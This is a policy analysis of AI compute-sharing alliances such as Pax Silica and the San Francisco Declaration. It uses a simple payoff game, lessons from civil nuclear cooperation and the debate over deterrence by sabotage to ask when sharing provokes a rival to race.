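### A game with three states

A simple game can show when sharing would lead a rival to speed up. A and B are allies deciding whether to share compute. Their rival, C, decides whether to race or show restraint. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

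| The allies | C | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't share | Restraint | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't share | Race | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Share | Restraint | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Share | Race | 4 | 3 | 3 |

C does best by holding back if the allies don't share, which gives it 5 instead of 4, and by racing if they do, which gives it 3 instead of 2. Whatever C does, A and B each gain from sharing, so they share and C races. All three end up worse off than if the allies had kept their compute separate and C had held back. The allies could avoid this by promising not to share, but only if C believed them.

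C's payoff of 2 from restraint reflects its uncertainty about what the allies will do. Suppose C sees a 50% chance that they will use the shared compute to build a military lead. Restraint is worth 5 to C if they don't and −1 if they do, because C would be unprepared, so it is worth 2 on average. Racing is expensive but protects C in both cases, so it is worth 3 either way. If *q* is the chance of military use, restraint is worth 5 − 6*q* on average. This falls below 3 when *q* exceeds one third, and C will then race.

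The allies can change C's reply in several ways. In the table below, C's payoff under military use rises from −1 to 2 if C notices that use in time to respond. If C races, it loses any access it has been offered.

| Change | Value of restraint to C | C's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Race |
| A ban on military use lowers *q* to 20% | 3.8 | Restraint |
| C has a 50% chance of noticing military use in time | 2.75 | Race |
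| C has an 80% chance of noticing it in time | 3.2 | Restraint |
| The allies offer C access worth 1.5 | 3.5 | Restraint |
| A 50% chance of noticing, plus access worth 0.5 | 3.25 | Restraint |

The last row shows that two weak measures can be enough together when neither is enough alone. Access strengthens the allies' rival, but if each ally loses less than 2 as a result, both still do better than if they had never shared.

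A ban on military use would not help if C's main fear were economic. Suppose the allies' companies would take so many of C's markets that restraint was worth only 2.5 to C even if the compute stayed civilian. C would then race even under a perfect ban, and the allies would also have to offer it access worth more than 0.5 to dissuade it.

The game can also represent deterrence by a strong coalition. If the allies are so far ahead that racing would give C a payoff of only 1, C will choose restraint and accept a payoff of 2. But C did much better before the allies began to share, so it will keep looking for a way to catch up or break up the coalition.

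Transparency can also increase risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that cut corners on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI. The danger was greater when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because teams in a close race could see that taking more risk might win it. It would therefore be safer to show C who is using the shared compute, and for what, than to show it how good the allies' latest models are.

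### The San Francisco Declaration

The largest American-led coalition on AI is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition to compete with China. India was not in the original group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it had joined by June 2026. That month, the European Commission announced that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). At a summit the same month, 35 governments signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

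On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

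The declaration covers two kinds of asset, as summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile buyer or thief a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. Five working groups will deal with:

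- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The ten-nation agreement creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

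The declaration's references to economic coercion and unauthorised transfers are almost certainly aimed at China, though it does not name the country. The UAE's signature is striking, given earlier American fears that chips sent there would end up in China.

The State Department's summary describes none of the measures that, in the game, could persuade a rival to hold back. The signatories promise one another "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the summary mentions no limits on their own military use of them, no inspections by outsiders and no offer to a country that shows restraint. These omissions are unsurprising, since the partners' purpose is to protect their technology, but they give Beijing no reassurance.

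China's public objections were mostly about exclusion. Its foreign ministry said that AI belongs to all humanity and that no one should form exclusive blocs around it, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper added that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs for everyone, and cited an Associated Press report that American export controls had sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers. A second article, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

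If these complaints reflect Beijing's main worry, offering it access would change its behaviour more than banning military use would. The complaints may not reflect that worry, because a government that feared an attack would have reasons to keep quiet about its weakness.

### China's rival coalition

China launched its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 member countries. Roytburg notes that none is a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in control. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

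China has fewer good chips to give its partners than the United States has, but it can give them model weights. Partners could keep the weights after a quarrel with Beijing, which makes the offer attractive but gives China less power over them than Washington has over a country waiting for its next shipment of chips.

Washington wants countries to choose between the two coalitions. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the June declaration, warning that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American one, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The draft reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that every country has the right to choose its own partners.

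Forcing countries to choose between the two coalitions seems unwise, because a country that belongs to both can carry messages between them and has a reason to oppose a complete split. Washington's main concern is that such a country could leak technology from one coalition to the other, but export licences and customer checks deal with that risk more directly than membership rules do.

Two separate blocs would help verification in one way. Aarne and Petrie think that chip security devices containing duplicate parts, one set from each side, would work best if the world had only two blocs, each made up of countries that trusted one another. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the devices, as long as they did not suspect the blocs of colluding.

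### Did the declaration provoke China?

The timing does not show that Pax Silica caused China to form a coalition, because Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. China's foreign ministry was already complaining about blocs in August 2026. Three days before the San Francisco signing, it accused Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restricting technology (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

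Xi Jinping also went ahead with his meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen four days after the declaration. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026) shows that, the day after the signing, the ministry was still promoting a planned summit there with the American and Russian presidents as a contribution to "strategic stability". China might have cancelled if it had seen the declaration as a serious threat, but it might equally have been angry and gone ahead because it wanted something else. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, which suggests that restrictions do give China a reason to talk.

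It is much harder to tell whether China sped up its AI work in response. The United States tightened its chip controls the day after the declaration, and Chinese companies have had a strong reason to replace American chips since the first broad controls in 2022. A few weeks of data could not separate the effect of the declaration from that of the controls. Better evidence would be a change in Chinese spending on chips or military AI that followed new alliance agreements but not new export controls.

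### Civil nuclear cooperation and the bomb

States have shared nuclear technology, which also has both civilian and military uses, for much longer than they have shared AI. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, including agreements to supply reactors and materials and to train scientists. He tested whether countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme.

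In a simple comparison, countries with at least one civilian nuclear cooperation agreement were about 500% more likely to start a weapons programme. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France started one without civilian help, and all did so before such help was widely available. The link persisted when Fuhrmann controlled for other factors, and was strongest for countries in frequent military disputes. He argued that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that their scientists can build one. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States.

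Weapons programmes remained rare even after a sixfold increase. Fewer than 20 countries began one after receiving civilian help, and most recipients never tried.

Critics question whether civilian nuclear agreements lead states to seek weapons, and which kinds of help matter. Christoph Bluth argued that a government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian technology as a first step, so its ambition could be the reason for the agreement. Fuhrmann used a statistical model that allowed agreements and weapons ambitions to influence each other, and still found that agreements had an effect. Matthew Kroenig's research suggests that the danger comes more narrowly from help with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium or designing weapons.

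In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that nuclear energy programmes did little to increase the chance that a country would seek or acquire a bomb. They make it technically easier to build one, but they also attract attention and leave the country with more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its access to finance and nuclear technology. Miller's result does not fully contradict Fuhrmann's, because Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements. Many countries signed agreements for research or training without ever building a power station, so they had no large civilian industry to protect.

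The comparison with AI holds in several ways. Chips and training also have civilian and military uses, and visiting scientists take their skills home. Fuhrmann's result for threatened countries is especially worrying for the UAE, which Iran has attacked and whose armed forces can now buy American AI chips without a licence. Miller's finding also seems relevant, because a country that depends on foreign chips has a lot to lose if its suppliers cut it off. Suppliers may have even more control over chips than over nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the main nuclear suppliers' group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

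AI is also harder to manage than nuclear technology in other ways. Building a bomb takes years and specialised plants, and it crosses a recognisable line, whereas a model that sorts hospital records can quickly be switched to sorting drone footage. Nobody can count the copies of a model file the way inspectors can weigh plutonium. However, a country's AI capability will fade faster than its nuclear capability if its supplier stops helping, because chips become obsolete within a few years while a reactor can run for decades.

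Fuhrmann also studied what recipients did rather than how their rivals reacted. The two are connected, since a rival has good reason to worry if civilian help does lead to weapons. Pakistan had begun its own bomb programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made Pakistan more determined. But that was a response to a test, and the nuclear record contains less evidence on whether a supply agreement alone would provoke a rival.

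### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every major power knows that the others can do this, none should try to pull far ahead.

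"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already largely deters states from seeking dominance in AI. To make this situation safer, it recommends that governments explain which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody has defined what counts as a bid for AI dominance or knows how a rival would recognise one. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay the project. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warn that threats against data centres could lead to war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the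 alternatives are worse.

The critics seem right that deterrence by sabotage would make crises less stable. A state that plans to sabotage a project has to act before the project succeeds or its owner moves it underground, so it has reason to attack early, even on uncertain evidence. An owner who expects this has reason to hide the work. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side protected its weapons, but deterrence by sabotage depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

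The risk of attack is a problem for data centres that partners own jointly or build in a host country. A site with several owners might be safer, because an attacker would anger them all, but an attack could also draw them all into a war. The host country faces the greatest physical danger and may have no say over the training run that provokes an attack.

France's nuclear cooperation with Iraq provoked a third state, Israel, to attack. In 1979 saboteurs damaged parts for the Osirak reactor while they were still in France. Outsiders could monitor the reactor site in Iraq, but Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who later studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had not been making a concentrated effort to build a bomb before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin one in secret.

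Protecting a campus from ordinary attack also weakens deterrence by sabotage. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of disabling any one site. If the UAE's planned campus were split into five independent sites, the chance of disabling all of them would be 17%. Splitting the campus would protect it well against Iranian missiles, but a major power that feared an AI breakthrough there would be less confident of stopping it later, and might attack before the sites were finished.

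The partners could reduce this danger by keeping frontier training out of the host country and using the site only to run finished models. Slow links between groups of chips would limit large training runs, and outsiders could inspect those links. A rival that trusted the inspections would have much less reason to attack. These limits would conflict with the aims of hosts such as the UAE that want to train their own frontier models, and with plans like Belfield's for allies to train them together.

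### When partners can share without provoking a race

In the game, sharing and restraint can coexist if the rival believes that military use is unlikely. Partners could earn some of that trust by reserving shared compute for civilian work and keeping records that outsiders can check. The nuclear evidence suggests applying the strictest limits to partners in military disputes, because they have the strongest reason to turn to military use later. The United States has done the opposite by exempting the Emirati armed forces. Some partnerships, such as Britain's with Ukraine, are military by design, so promises of civilian use cannot reassure rivals. The partners could still state which weapons they will not build together.

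Suppliers also need to keep some control after delivery. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant because it still needed American help. A supplier that ships chips in yearly batches under renewable licences keeps similar influence, but one that hands over finished model weights or grants permanent exemptions keeps very little. This influence would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted the supplier to use it, and China may worry more about American intentions than about Emirati ones.

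The rival must have a good chance of noticing a military shift while it can still respond. In the game, that chance must be more than two thirds if visibility is the only safeguard. Gan's model of a pause in AI development also depends on having time to respond. Advance notice of large shared data centres, including their owners and main uses, would be a modest start. It would not reveal how close either side was to a breakthrough, so it should avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found.

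China would also need to gain something from restraint. NATO offered talks when it announced its missiles, and Amodei and Belfield would both eventually offer rivals a place in the system. Pax Silica includes no such offer. Offering China access to American models on servers controlled by the models' owners would be less risky than offering chips, because access would be easier to withdraw. China's complaints about exclusion suggest it might be interested, although its leaders could refuse to depend on a service that Washington can switch off.
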